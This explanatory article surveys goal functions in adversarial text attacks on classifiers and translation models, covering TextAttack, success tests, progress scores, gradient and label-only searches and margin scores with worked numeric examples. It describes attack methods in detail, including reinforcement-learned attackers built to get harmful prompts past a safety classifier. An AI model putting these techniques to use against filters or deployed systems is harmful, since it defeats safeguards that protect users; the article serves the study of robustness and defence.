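# Goal functions in adversarial attacks on language models and classifiers: classification and sequence-to-sequence, targeted and untargeted

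## What a goal function is and what the attacker can observe

An adversarial attack on a language-processing model alters an input text until the model's output meets a condition set by the attacker. The goal function is the part of the attack that states this condition. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes an open-source library for running such attacks and gives an example from a film review. A sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive or negative, gives "Perfect performance by the actor" a 99% probability of being positive. Changing "Perfect" to "Spotless" makes the same classifier give a 100% probability of negative.

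The classifier here is the victim model, and the "Spotless" sentence is the altered input. The correct label for both sentences is "positive", since calling a performance spotless is praise. The attack depends on the correct label staying the same, but the goal function can't check this because it takes in only the victim model's output.

### The four parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues build every attack from a transformation, a set of constraints, a search method and a goal function. The transformation proposes changes, such as swapping a word for a near-synonym or deleting a character. The constraints reject changes that stray too far from the original, for instance by altering too many words or turning a noun into a verb. The search method picks which of the remaining candidates to try and which to build on, since there are too many to try them all. If each of $m$ words has $k$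 possible replacements, there are $k^m$ altered texts, or $10^{19}$ for a 19-word review with ten replacements per word. The goal function evaluates the victim model's output for each candidate.

Two well-known attacks, one by Alzantot and colleagues (2018) and the other, TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues (2019), show why the split is useful. Both swap words for near-synonyms and accept any wrong label, but they differ in their constraints and search. Alzantot's attack uses a genetic algorithm to evolve a population of altered texts, while TextFooler ranks the words by importance and replaces them one at a time.

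An altered input can also meet the attacker's goal while violating a constraint. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) changed "100°F" to "102°F" in an English cry for help, and Google's translator, as of April 2020, rendered the temperature in German as 22°C. In the survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) point out that a constraint on meaning would rule out this change, because 102 is not 100, but would allow changing "over" to "above".

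A goal function has two parts, a success test and a progress score. The test is a yes-or-no condition on the output, and the attack ends when the output meets it. The score is a number that rises as the output nears the goal, and the search uses it to choose between candidates that fail the test. TextAttack's *Goal Functions API Reference* defines the term in the same way. For the film review, the test is whether "positive" has stopped being the most probable label, and the score can be how far its probability has fallen. Suppose one replacement word takes "positive" from 99% to 97% and another takes it to 70%. Both fail the test, but the second has a higher score, so the search favors it.

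The attack success rate, usually the main result reported, is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack meets its goal. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* gives an example with 200 film reviews and DeepWordBug, an attack that makes typo-like character changes. The classifier had already misclassified 43 reviews, so the attack skipped them. It succeeded on 128 of the other 157, a success rate of 81.5%, and accuracy over the whole set fell from 78.5% to 14.5%.

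Once those 43 are skipped, the model's original label is also the correct one on every remaining review, so either can serve as the reference output, the output against which the goal function compares the new one. In translation the choice matters, because a model's first translation usually differs from the dataset's human translation. The library's descriptions are inconsistent on this point. In its 2020 paper, one of its text goals compares against the original output, but in the current documentation the same goal compares against "the reference translation".

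According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), researchers demonstrated attacks of this type on linear spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently used gradients to find them for neural networks and other models. One of those groups, working on images, wrote the goal into its optimisation problem, which was to find the smallest change that produces a chosen class. For text, NIST singles out Jia and Liang's 2017 attack, which fooled reading-comprehension systems by adding misleading sentences. A year later, *Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018) attacked translation and summarisation models. The code for all this work was in separate repositories, which made comparison hard. Morris and colleagues made a useful, largely organisational contribution by turning the goal into a module that a researcher could swap without rewriting the search.

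### What the victim model returns

A classifier has a fixed list of labels and returns a number for each. These numbers start out as logits, raw scores with no fixed scale, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of label $i$, and the predicted label is the one with the highest probability. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. With two labels, a gap of about 4.6 gives the 99% of the "Perfect" sentence. Changing the word to "Spotless" gave the other label a probability that rounds to 100%, so it must have moved the gap by roughly ten or more. A goal function is simple to define here, because the success test compares one label with another and a single probability can serve as the score.

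A sequence-to-sequence (seq2seq) model takes text and outputs text. In the recurrent version that Cheng and colleagues attacked, an encoder processes the input words in order and condenses them into a vector $c$. A decoder then writes the output one word at a time. At step $t$, it takes $c$ and the word it has just produced, computes a vector of logits $z_t$ with one entry for every word in the output vocabulary, and applies the softmax to get a probability distribution $p_t$. A decoding rule then picks a word from $p_t$. The simplest rule picks the most probable word. Newer designs have replaced the recurrent network, but they still produce a distribution for each output word or word-piece and decode text from those distributions.

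A ten-word output from a sequence-to-sequence model with a 30,000-word vocabulary has about $6 \times 10^{44}$ possible values, and several of them may be good translations, so there is no single probability of a correct output for the attacker to lower. The test for success has to compare texts, and the attack's designer must choose how. Roth and colleagues found no standard goals for seq2seq attacks and had to borrow their terms from classification.

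Large language models output text, but people often use them as classifiers. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) attacks models used this way. The model receives an instruction and a text and answers in words, and a further step maps the answer to a label. The attacker gets a label, as with any classifier, but may not get a probability for each label.

### Any wrong output, or a particular one

An untargeted goal accepts any wrong output and, as *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals* (2026) observes, need not specify which one. A targeted goal requires a particular output or a feature of it, such as a word that must appear. Both kinds of goal are used with classifiers and sequence-to-sequence models.

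| Victim model | Untargeted goal | Targeted goal |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | A report on a football match lands in any news section except sport | The same report lands in the business section |
| Sequence-to-sequence | A translated recipe comes out wrong, no matter how | A translated heat warning says 22°C |

Roth and colleagues note that the distinction between targeted and untargeted goals disappears when there are only two labels. The "Spotless" review meets both goals because "negative" is the only wrong label.

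The line between targeted and untargeted goals is less clear for text output. One of Cheng and colleagues' goals requires every word of the output to differ from the word originally in its position. Roth and colleagues classify this goal as targeted, but it is better described as a strict untargeted goal because it doesn't require any particular word to appear. Cheng and colleagues made it strict because an attack could otherwise succeed by changing a "the", which they expected their method to manage every time.

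Published attacks are spread very unevenly across the four cells. Of the 16 that Morris and colleagues list as implemented in their library, TextAttack, 13 aim at any wrong label, and only one of those, DeepWordBug, can also aim at a chosen label. One attack shrinks the input while keeping the prediction the same. The remaining two, Seq2Sick and Morpheus, attack text output. Seq2Sick uses the every-word goal, while Morpheus is designed to lower a translation's BLEU score, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share. As of October 2026, TextAttack documents 24 attacks with a similar distribution. Twenty aim at any wrong label (two of them with a chosen label as an option), one shrinks the input, and two attack text output. The last, Bad Characters, uses invisible or look-alike characters and can be run with any of seven goals, for labels or for text.

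Some of the imbalance is specific to the library. Roth and colleagues' survey, from about the same time as the original 16, lists 15 papers with classification goals and 10 with seq2seq goals, counting one paper under both. These tallies are also weak evidence of what someone with a motive would choose. Wallace and colleagues give two reasons to attack a deployed system, to get past a fake-news filter and to make a translator produce offensive text, and both require a particular result.

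### What the attacker can observe

A goal function can use only what the attacker can get from the victim model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model itself and can compute gradients, which estimate how much each possible change to the input would move the progress score without having to try it. NIST's broader definition of white-box access also includes the training data and the architecture, but gradients are the most useful part for guiding a search.

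Score-based access is narrower. The attacker submits texts and receives probabilities or logits, so it can still compute the progress score, but each reading requires a query, meaning one call to the model. Under label-only access, which NIST calls "decision-based", the attacker receives only the final output. With a classifier, the attacker can still test for success but can't see progress towards it. The label stays "positive" until it flips, so a candidate that nearly worked looks the same as one that did nothing.

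An attacker who sees only the final output learns more from a translation model than from a classifier, because that output is a whole sentence and the attacker can measure how much it has changed. TextAttack's goal functions for text output need only this access, since translation models in the library take in strings and return strings. The original Seq2Sick needed white-box access because it used gradients of the logits. The library's version also aims to change every output word, but it replaces the gradient method with synonym swaps and a greedy search. The name of an attack therefore does not establish what the attacker could see, so it is worth checking which implementation produced a reported result.

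*Learning to Attack* (2020) found only a few label-only attacks on text. It also described a "blind" category, in which the attacker knows nothing about the victim model and seldom does well. Recent work on language models treats the label-only setting as the realistic one. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) gives its attacker the predicted label and 50 sample texts, but no gradients, architecture or probabilities. *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals* uses no task feedback during the search and measures the damage only after choosing the text to insert.

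An attacker with limited access can also build a copy of the victim model. Wallace and colleagues studied commercial translators from Google, Bing and Systran, which returned translations without probabilities. The researchers sent them ordinary sentences, about 4.5 million for English to German, and trained copies on the replies. On English-to-German news, the copies scored within 0.6 BLEU points of the originals, which scored between about 28 and 33. The researchers estimated that the training data could cost as little as $10. They then ran white-box attacks on the copies, using them to compute the progress score, and used the real services only for the final success test.

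## The progress score: how a search knows it is getting closer

Until an attack succeeds, the success test gives the same answer for every candidate, so each failure rules out one text without giving any reason to prefer one of the others. If one in a billion altered texts flips the label, an attacker who tries them at random will need about a billion queries.

A progress score gives the search a reason to keep a change that does not yet meet the attack's goal. For attacks that accept any wrong label, *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) uses one minus the probability of the correct label, though the gap between that probability and the probability of the most likely wrong label would also work. For translation, the score could measure damage to the output. The attacker can then combine changes that each fail alone into a successful attack, provided that their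 effects add up.

### Greedy search with word importance ranking

Many attacks on classifiers, TextFooler among them, spend their first queries finding out which words matter. The attacker submits the original text, then submits it again with one word deleted, or masked by a placeholder for an unknown word, and repeats this for every word. The importance of word $w_i$ is the resulting fall in the probability of the correct label $y$:

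$$I(w_i) = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \text{ without } w_i)$$

The attacker ranks the words by importance and starts with the most important one. It tries every replacement that the constraints allow and keeps the one with the highest score. It then moves to the next word with that change in place. The search stops when the label flips, the words run out, or the attacker has used up its query budget, the maximum number of calls to the victim model.

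Here is the procedure on a five-word review, with three replacements available for each word. All the numbers are invented.

| Text submitted | Probability of "positive" | Score | Queries so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripping story, superbly acted throughout | 0.96 | 0.04 | 1 |
| "Gripping" deleted | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2 |
| "story" deleted | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3 |
| "superbly" deleted | 0.62 | 0.38 | 4 |
| "acted" deleted | 0.93 | 0.07 | 5 |
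| "throughout" deleted | 0.97 | 0.03 | 6 |
| "superbly" becomes "expertly" | 0.71 | 0.29 | 7 |
| "superbly" becomes "excellently" | 0.78 | 0.22 | 8 |
| "superbly" becomes "splendidly" | 0.58 | 0.42 | 9 |
| "splendidly" kept, "Gripping" becomes "Riveting" | 0.55 | 0.45 | 10 |
| "splendidly" kept, "Gripping" becomes "Absorbing" | 0.52 | 0.48 | 11 |
| "splendidly" kept, "Gripping" becomes "Engrossing" | 0.41 | 0.59 | 12 |

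"Superbly" ranks first with an importance of 0.34, followed by "Gripping" with 0.16. "Throughout" ranks last because deleting it made the classifier slightly more confident. The attack succeeds on the twelfth query with "Engrossing story, splendidly acted throughout", which is still a favorable review.

A greedy search without the ranking would try all 15 single replacements, keep the best, and then try the 12 replacements for the other four words. If it settled on the same two swaps, it would use 28 queries, including the first. Trying every combination would mean up to 1,023 altered texts. Ranking saves more queries on longer texts, because the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of words with ranking and with the square of that number in plain greedy search.

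Ranking words by deletion measures the effect of losing a word rather than the effect of its available replacements, so a word can rank highly even if it has no acceptable synonym. To address this, PWWS, an attack from 2019, multiplies the effect of masking a word by the best score that any of its replacements achieves, but this requires trying every replacement.

Queries cost money, and a stream of near-identical texts may also expose the attacker. In TextAttack, the query budget is a setting of the goal function. It is unlimited by default, and the goal function signals when the budget runs out.

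### Comparing search methods under one goal

Researchers who proposed a new search method often also changed the constraints or the list of replacements, so a higher success rate could have come from those changes instead of the search. Yoo and colleagues changed only the search, keeping the goal, score, replacements and constraints fixed. They attacked BERT, a 2018 language model they used as a classifier, and an older recurrent network. The tasks were classifying sentiment in Yelp and film reviews and, with the SNLI dataset, predicting whether one sentence follows from another.

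The methods included beam search, which keeps several of the best texts after each round, while greedy search keeps only one. Two others, the genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimisation, evolve a population of 60 texts. These are the results for BERT on Yelp reviews, with synonyms from the WordNet dictionary. The query counts are averages per successful attack.

| Search method | Attack success rate | Queries |
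|---|---|---|
| Ranking by gradient | 53.7% | 94 |
| Random word order | 53.9% | 118 |
| Ranking by deletion | 54.3% | 238 |
| PWWS ranking | 58.2% | 395 |
| Plain greedy search | 63.2% | 1,480 |
| Genetic algorithm | 62.1% | 8,257 |
| Beam search, keeping 8 texts | 67.3% | 9,674 |
| Particle swarm optimisation | 74.9% | 28,971 |

Particle swarm optimisation succeeded most often here, but it took about 120 times as many queries as ranking by deletion. With one outlier excluded, its success rate across all settings was only 1.2% higher than that of the eight-text beam search, but it used 6.3 times as many queries. The genetic algorithm did even worse, needing more queries than the same beam search in 11 of 15 settings and beating its success rate in only one.

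The random-order row weakens the case for word importance ranking, since visiting the words in random order worked almost as well as ranking them by deletion. But with replacements from a different dictionary, HowNet, random order reached only 72.3%, against 91.9% for ranking by deletion. Order can matter because the constraints compare the whole altered text with the original, so swapping an unimportant word uses up part of the permitted difference. It is unclear why order mattered so much more with HowNet.

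The choice of replacements affected the results more than the choice of search. With the same goal and deletion ranking, the success rate against BERT on Yelp was 33.7%, 54.3% or 91.9%, depending on which of three sets of replacements and constraints the attack used. A success rate therefore means little unless it is reported with what the attacker was allowed to change.

The best search method also depends on the query budget. On Yelp and film reviews, the ranking methods did well within the first few queries, but plain greedy and beam search overtook them with larger budgets. On SNLI's short texts, ranking could waste queries. In one setting, plain greedy search took 7 queries per success and succeeded slightly more often than deletion ranking, which took 22. The success rates are specific to classifiers from 2020, but the growth in queries with text length comes from the search procedure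 and should apply to newer victim models too.

### Estimating the score from its gradient

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) shows how an attacker with white-box access can use gradients to choose swaps in a text. The score is the classifier's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, so it rises as that probability falls.

A neural network represents each word as a vector, so swapping word $w$ for word $w'$ moves part of the input from one point to another. The gradient of the loss $L$ at $w$ gives the slope in every direction from that point. If the slope stayed the same all the way to $w'$, the change in loss would be

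$$L(w') - L(w) \approx (w' - w) \cdot \nabla_w L$$

In an invented two-dimensional example, $w$ is (1.0, 0.2) and the gradient is (−2, 1). Moving to a candidate at (0.4, 0.5) changes the vector by (−0.6, 0.3), so the estimated rise in loss is 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5. For a candidate at (0.9, 0.6), the estimated rise is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, so the attacker prefers the first. The attacker can rank every candidate in the vocabulary with one forward pass through the model and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. *CamoDocs* (2026), an attack on systems that retrieve documents for a language model, uses the estimate because exact scoring would need a forward pass for every word-piece in the vocabulary at each step.

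The original HotFlip mostly swapped characters. With a beam of 10 texts, ten changes, a 200-character text and a 70-character alphabet, its search needs on the order of 100 forward and 100 backward passes, whereas scoring every swap exactly would take about 1.4 million forward passes. It fooled a news-topic classifier on more than 90% of articles, even when success required the wrong label to have a probability of at least 0.9. Swapping whole words was much less successful, and Ebrahimi and colleagues found only 41 successful examples, 2% of the correctly classified sentences. They blamed their strict constraints, which required close synonyms, and they counted only examples with one or two swaps.

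The estimate fails when the slope changes between $w$ and $w'$. This happens often, because words sit at separate points and the attacker cannot move between them in small steps. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) compared the estimated ranking of swaps with the true one in an attack on document retrieval. The estimate picked the best swap 9% of the time and placed it in the top ten 58% of the time, which makes it poor for choosing a single swap but reasonable for drawing up a shortlist. A common form of the attack picks a position at random, uses the gradient to shortlist replacements and then computes the exact loss for each of them. Su and colleagues instead spread a shortlist of 150 across a passage of 30 word pieces, taking the five best candidates at every position. On one retrieval model, this raised the attack's success rate by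 15 to 17 percentage points.

The gradient also describes only the current text, so HotFlip recomputes it before each further swap. A developer can train a model to have misleading gradients. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) did this to a sentiment classifier so that HotFlip would usually waste its first swap on the first word. One swap was enough for 31.7% of texts on the original model, and a similar share needed two on the altered one.

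A search can use gradients to choose which words to replace, as well as to choose the replacements. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) uses the size of the gradient at each word as its importance, which removes the need for a query per word. With this ranking in place of deletion, TextFooler's running time on 1,000 film reviews fell from 17,268 seconds to 8,760. Although gradients require more access to the model, deletion or masking worked at least as well in 12 of 15 settings in the benchmark by Yoo and colleagues.

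An attacker who sees probabilities but no gradients can still estimate which way to move a word's vector to raise the score. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) describes an attack that tries a few neighbors of the word and estimates this direction from the changes in score. It then moves the vector that way and takes the nearest real word. Testing each neighbor takes a query, so the attack can save queries by stopping early if one is already good enough.

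### Searching with labels alone

Under label-only access, the first 11 queries in the worked example would all have returned "positive", and every word would have had the same importance. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, got round this by finding a success first, however distorted, and repairing it afterwards. Their attack solves

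$$\max_{x'} S(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x)$$

where $f$ is the victim model's label and $S$ is the similarity between the original and altered texts. A separate sentence encoder computes $S$, so the number that guides the search describes the input, and the victim model supplies only the yes-or-no test.

The attack has three stages. It first replaces random words with synonyms picked at random from the 50 nearest to each word, until the label flips or it has changed 30% of the text. It then puts original words back, starting with those that restore the most similarity, and stops before the label would flip back. Finally, a genetic algorithm evolves a population of up to 30 texts for at most 100 rounds. It swaps in the original words or closer synonyms, combines texts and discards any that no longer fool the classifier.

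On long film reviews from IMDB, the label-only attack succeeded against BERT 98.9% of the time and cut its accuracy from 90% to 1.1%. The random start alone changed 20.1% of the words, but only 3.1% were changed in the finished texts. TextFooler, which uses probabilities, left accuracy at 13.6% and changed 6.1% of the words. This comparison doesn't show that labels are more useful than probabilities, because the searches also differed. TextFooler runs a quick greedy search and rejects any text below a similarity threshold, while Maheshwary and colleagues ran a long search and tried to maximize similarity without requiring a minimum. They measured accuracy, words changed and grammatical errors, but not the number of queries.

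Later label-only attacks try to reduce the number of queries. TextHoaxer and LeapAttack estimate gradients from changes in the label, and HQA-Attack tests a single intermediate synonym to choose a direction instead of querying the whole list. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) counts how often a change at each position has coincided with a flipped label, which gives a rough ranking of word importance without probabilities. It uses these counts, together with similarity and fluency, to choose which candidates to query.

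They also tested the attacks under fixed budgets. The table shows three of them against BERT on film reviews averaging 20 words.

| Attack | Access | Success, 50 queries | Words changed | Success, 150 queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Probabilities | 13.7% | 11.4% | 73.2% | 14.9% |
| Genetic attack of 2020 | Label only | 90.7% | 31.0% | 94.6% | 24.1% |
| LBA | Label only | 90.7% | 14.0% | 94.6% | 12.1% |

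TextFooler does badly with 50 queries partly because it uses about 20 of those queries to rank the words of an average review. The label-only attacks can change several words without first measuring the effect of any of them. These attacks have identical success rates because they share the same random start, and their later stages affect only the quality of the result.

Quality is a serious problem at this length. Guo and colleagues asked GPT-4o to label the altered reviews from the 50-query runs. It gave the original label to only 66% of the reviews altered by LBA, compared with 91.5% of the unaltered reviews. Some of the labels that differed from the original were probably correct, because the synonyms had changed what the review said. On the longer IMDB reviews, with 400 queries, GPT-4o gave the original label to 92% of LBA's altered reviews and 93% of the unaltered ones.

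Other researchers have given label-only attacks far larger query budgets. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists four with 1,000 queries each, all of which left BERT with 1.3% accuracy on SNLI. TextFooler left it with 4% after an average of 60 queries. Chen and colleagues warn that this is not a like-for-like comparison, since both the feedback and the budgets differ. *PivotAttack* (2026) starts from the original text instead of a distorted one and looks for "pivot" words that keep the prediction from changing. It reports higher success with fewer queries than earlier label-only attacks.

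"Hard label" is a common name for label-only access, but code that uses the term doesn't always limit the search to labels. TextAttack's HardLabelClassification goal function computes its score as one minus the model's output for the correct label. If the victim model returns probabilities, a search that uses this goal function has score-based access.

### Changing the shape of the score

A score can also train an attacker. Chen and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Their attacking model proposes replacement words, and its reward depends on how much the replacements reduce the victim model's confidence in the correct label. Writing $c$ for the confidence before the change and $c'$ for the confidence after it, they compared three rewards:

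$$r_A = c - c' \qquad r_B = \text{sigmoid}(c - c') \qquad r_C = c\,(c - c')$$

The first reward is the raw drop in the victim model's confidence. The second passes the drop through the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The third multiplies the drop by the original confidence, so the same drop counts for more when the original confidence was higher. For example, a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 and a fall from 0.60 to 0.20 both score 0.40 under the first reward and about 0.60 under the second, but they score 0.38 and 0.24 under the third.

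The choice of reward makes no difference to a search on a single text, because the original confidence is fixed and all three rewards rank the candidates in the same order. The choice can matter only in training, where the size of a reward determines how strongly each example affects the attacking model relative to the others.

The measured difference between the three rewards was negligible. Chen and colleagues trained attackers with 99 combinations of the three rewards, 11 weightings between the reward and a similarity term, and three limits on the number of words changed. They used prompts that a language model should refuse, and took the confidence of a safety classifier as $c$. Across the combinations, between 64% and 80% of the responses were still safe after the attacks, with a mean of 71% and a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. No reward was consistently better, but they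 gave no separate average for each. They kept the raw drop because it was simple.

The mathematics gives some reason to expect this result. A drop in probability lies between −1 and 1, where the sigmoid is close to a straight line, so the second reward is roughly one half plus a quarter of the first. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the average direction of the updates in this kind of training. The three versions were also identical in nine of the 99 combinations, because the weight on the confidence reward was zero.

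The test was also too small to detect a modest difference. It used 50 prompts, so a single prompt changed the result by two percentage points. Its results were a poor predictor of performance on other prompts. Four trained attackers each left 68% of responses safe on this small set, but between 2% and 22% safe on a separate one.

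## Goals against classifiers: any wrong label or one chosen label

Most of the searches described so far try to lower the probability of the correct label. If a classifier has two labels, any probability the correct label loses goes to the wrong one. With three or more, it can spread over several wrong labels, and the attacker may care which ones gain. Even an attacker who would accept any wrong label can misjudge how close a candidate is to success by looking only at the correct label's probability.

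### The two success tests

Write $y$ for the correct label, $t$ for the wrong label the attacker wants, and $p_i(x')$ for the probability the classifier gives to label $i$ on the altered text $x'$. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks*, define the two tests as

$$\arg\max_i\, p_i(x') \neq y \;\;\text{(untargeted)} \qquad\quad \arg\max_i\, p_i(x') = t \;\;\text{(targeted)}$$

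where arg max picks out the label with the highest probability.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), which is about images, defines both goals by a set of accepted labels. The attack succeeds when the predicted label is in the set. For a targeted goal the set contains only $t$, and for an untargeted goal it contains every label except $y$. An attacker could also choose a set between these two. For example, someone trying to get a message past a filter with the labels "spam", "phishing", "newsletter" and "personal" would accept either "newsletter" or "personal".

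The standard progress scores are $1 - p(y)$ for an untargeted goal and $p(t)$ for a targeted one, and TextAttack uses both. Each is the total probability of the labels that meet the goal.

### An example with four news labels

Suppose a classifier sorts news reports into World, Sports, Business and Technology, and correctly labels one report as World. The attacker has three candidate edits to the report, none of which changes the predicted label yet. The numbers are invented.

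| Text | World | Sports | Business | Technology | 1 − p(World) | World's lead over the runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Candidate A | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| Candidate B | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Candidate C | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.18 |

The score 1 − p(World) ranks C first, because C lowers World's probability the most. But C spreads that probability over the three other labels, and the most probable of them, Sports, is still 0.18 below World. Under A, Sports is only 0.04 below. If the next swap lowered World's logit by 0.3 and left the other logits unchanged, A's label would change to Sports, while C's would still be World.

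The score goes wrong because it adds up the probabilities of all the wrong labels, while the classifier picks the single most probable label. With four labels, the correct label always ranks first if its probability is above 0.5 and never does if it is below 0.25. Between those values, p(World) alone doesn't determine whether the attack has succeeded. All three candidates are in that range, as is a text with probabilities (0.48, 0.49, 0.02, 0.01), which has already flipped to Sports but scores only 0.52, less than C. The range widens as the number of labels grows, and with 14 labels it runs from about 0.07 to 0.5.

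An attacker who wants the report labeled Technology should choose B, which raises p(Technology) from 0.03 to 0.35, even though B has the lowest untargeted score of the three candidates. A is best for Sports and C for Business.

The targeted score can also be misleading. A text with probabilities (0.61, 0.02, 0.01, 0.36) has a higher p(Technology) than B (0.36 versus 0.35), but p(World) exceeds p(Technology) by 0.25 in that text and by only 0.13 in B.

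### Cross-entropy and the margin score

Two other common scores are cross-entropy, the loss that HotFlip uses, and the margin, which compares the logits $z$ of two labels.

| Score | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | $1 - p(y)$ | $p(t)$ |
| Cross-entropy | $-\log p(y)$ | $\log p(t)$ |
| Margin | $\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$ | $z_t - \max_{i \neq t} z_i$ |

On a single text, cross-entropy ranks candidates in the same order as the probability score, since $-\log p(y)$ rises whenever $p(y)$ falls. So it also ranks C first. The gradients of the two scores point in the same direction, so a search that uses the gradient only to rank swaps gives the same ranking with either score.

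The gradients of $p(t)$ and $\log p(t)$ differ in length, which matters when an attack weighs the score against a penalty for changing the text. With respect to the target's logit, the slope of $p(t)$ is $p(t)(1 - p(t))$ and the slope of $\log p(t)$ is $1 - p(t)$. If the target label Technology starts with a probability of 0.03, these slopes are about 0.03 and 0.97. An attack that uses $p(t)$ as its score therefore starts with a very small gradient, which the penalty can easily outweigh.

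When an attacker adds up scores over many texts, cross-entropy can also reward making the classifier more wrong about texts it already misclassifies. Lowering the correct label's probability from 0.10 to 0.01 adds 2.3 to the cross-entropy but only 0.09 to the probability score. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2020) uses cross-entropy to find a single phrase that works on many texts. The word-swapping "Geometry Attack" in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) uses it on one text at a time.

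The margin score avoids the mistake with C. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *SemAttack*, take it from 2016 work by Carlini and Wagner and add a cap, $\kappa$. They write it as a loss to minimize. With the sign reversed so that higher is better, the two versions are

$$s_{\text{untargeted}} = \min\left(\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y,\; \kappa\right) \qquad s_{\text{targeted}} = \min\left(z_t - \max_{i \neq t} z_i,\; \kappa\right)$$

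The margin is positive when the attack has succeeded and negative when it hasn't, so the score is always consistent with the success test. An attacker who sees only probabilities can compute it too, because the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For the untargeted goal, A scores −0.10, B −0.32 and C −0.60, so A ranks first. With Technology as the target, A scores −2.13, B −0.32 and C −0.80, so B ranks first.

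The cap sets how far past the boundary the attack aims. With $\kappa = 0$, a targeted score stops rising when the target is as probable as its closest rival. With $\kappa = 2$, it keeps rising until the target is about 7.4 times as probable as that rival. A higher cap gives a more confident wrong answer but may require larger changes to the text. *T3* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2019) searches for a value that balances the success rate against preserving the meaning.

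SemAttack needs white-box access. It adds a small change to each word's vector and uses gradient descent to minimize the size of that change minus a constant times the margin score. After each step, it replaces each word with the permitted word closest to the changed vector. The penalty on size keeps most words unchanged.

The margin is still only a guide, since it measures the gap to one rival at a time. Sports may be 0.04 behind World in A, but if none of the remaining replacements can raise Sports or lower World any further, an attack that continues from A will fail. The closest rival can also change between steps, so a search may use a few swaps to raise Sports and then switch to Business.

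TextAttack converts a classifier's outputs to probabilities before computing a score, so its built-in goals don't use the logit margin. This makes little difference to a search that only ranks candidates, as long as the probabilities are exact. If the gap between two logits falls from 12 to 10, the probability of the leading label falls from 0.999994 to 0.999955. But a service that rounds probabilities to two decimal places would return 1.00 both times, and the attacker would see no progress.

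### Whether a chosen label is harder to reach

With two labels, as in the "Spotless" review, the two goals coincide, and so do their scores. The probabilities add up to one, so $1 - p(y) = p(t)$, and each margin compares the same two logits. *To Transfer or Not to Transfer* (2020) nevertheless marks some attacks as targeted and others as non-targeted in a table of attacks on IMDB film reviews, which are either positive or negative. On this task the terms describe how researchers presented their attacks, so a 97% "targeted" success rate isn't more impressive than a 94% "non-targeted" one because of the term.

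With more than two labels, every targeted success is also an untargeted success, because the target label $t$ is itself a wrong label, but an untargeted attack can also succeed with some other wrong label. If the inputs, victim model and constraints stay the same, an attacker who tries every permitted change will therefore succeed at least as often when any wrong label counts.

In practice, attacks test only a tiny fraction of the possible altered texts. The score determines which ones, so targeted and untargeted searches test different texts, and either can find a success that the other misses.

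Suppose the constraints allow two swaps in the World report. A greedy search that scores swaps by 1 − p(World) keeps C, and the best second swap gives (0.36, 0.24, 0.21, 0.19), so the label is still World. A greedy search that targets Technology keeps B, and its second swap gives (0.42, 0.10, 0.04, 0.44). This changes the label to Technology, so the targeted search meets both goals on a text where the untargeted search meets neither.

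A targeted attack can therefore have a higher success rate than an untargeted one even when both are measured correctly. When this happens in a fair comparison, the untargeted search has missed successes it could have found. An attacker who wants any wrong label could recover some of them by running a targeted search for each wrong label and stopping at the first success, though this could take several times as many queries.

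### Variants in TextAttack

TextAttack's untargeted goal has an optional threshold for the probability of the correct label. If it is set, the attack succeeds when that probability falls below the threshold, whether or not the predicted label has changed. With a threshold of 0.5, all three candidates in the news example would count as successes even though the classifier still labels the report as World. With a threshold of 0.25 or lower, any success on a four-label task must also have changed the label.

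Pushing a classifier's confidence in the correct label below a low threshold is harder than only changing the predicted label. One experiment in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (2018) required this confidence to fall below 0.1, so that the classifier would misclassify the texts confidently. The attack had to change a much larger share of the words than in earlier experiments.

The untargeted goal also covers models that return a single number, such as a predicted rating, instead of a list of probabilities. If no threshold is set, an attack succeeds when the prediction is at least 0.5 away from the correct value, and that distance is used as the score.

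For a targeted goal, the TextAttack code treats the attack as complete if the top label is the target or if the text's correct label was already the target. Without the second condition, an attack aimed at Technology would try to push misclassified technology reports towards their correct label. Such reports instead count as complete before the attacker has changed a word. TextAttack's *Attack Class* has a "skipped" result besides success and failure, and goal functions allow skipping by default, so these texts should normally be left out of the count.

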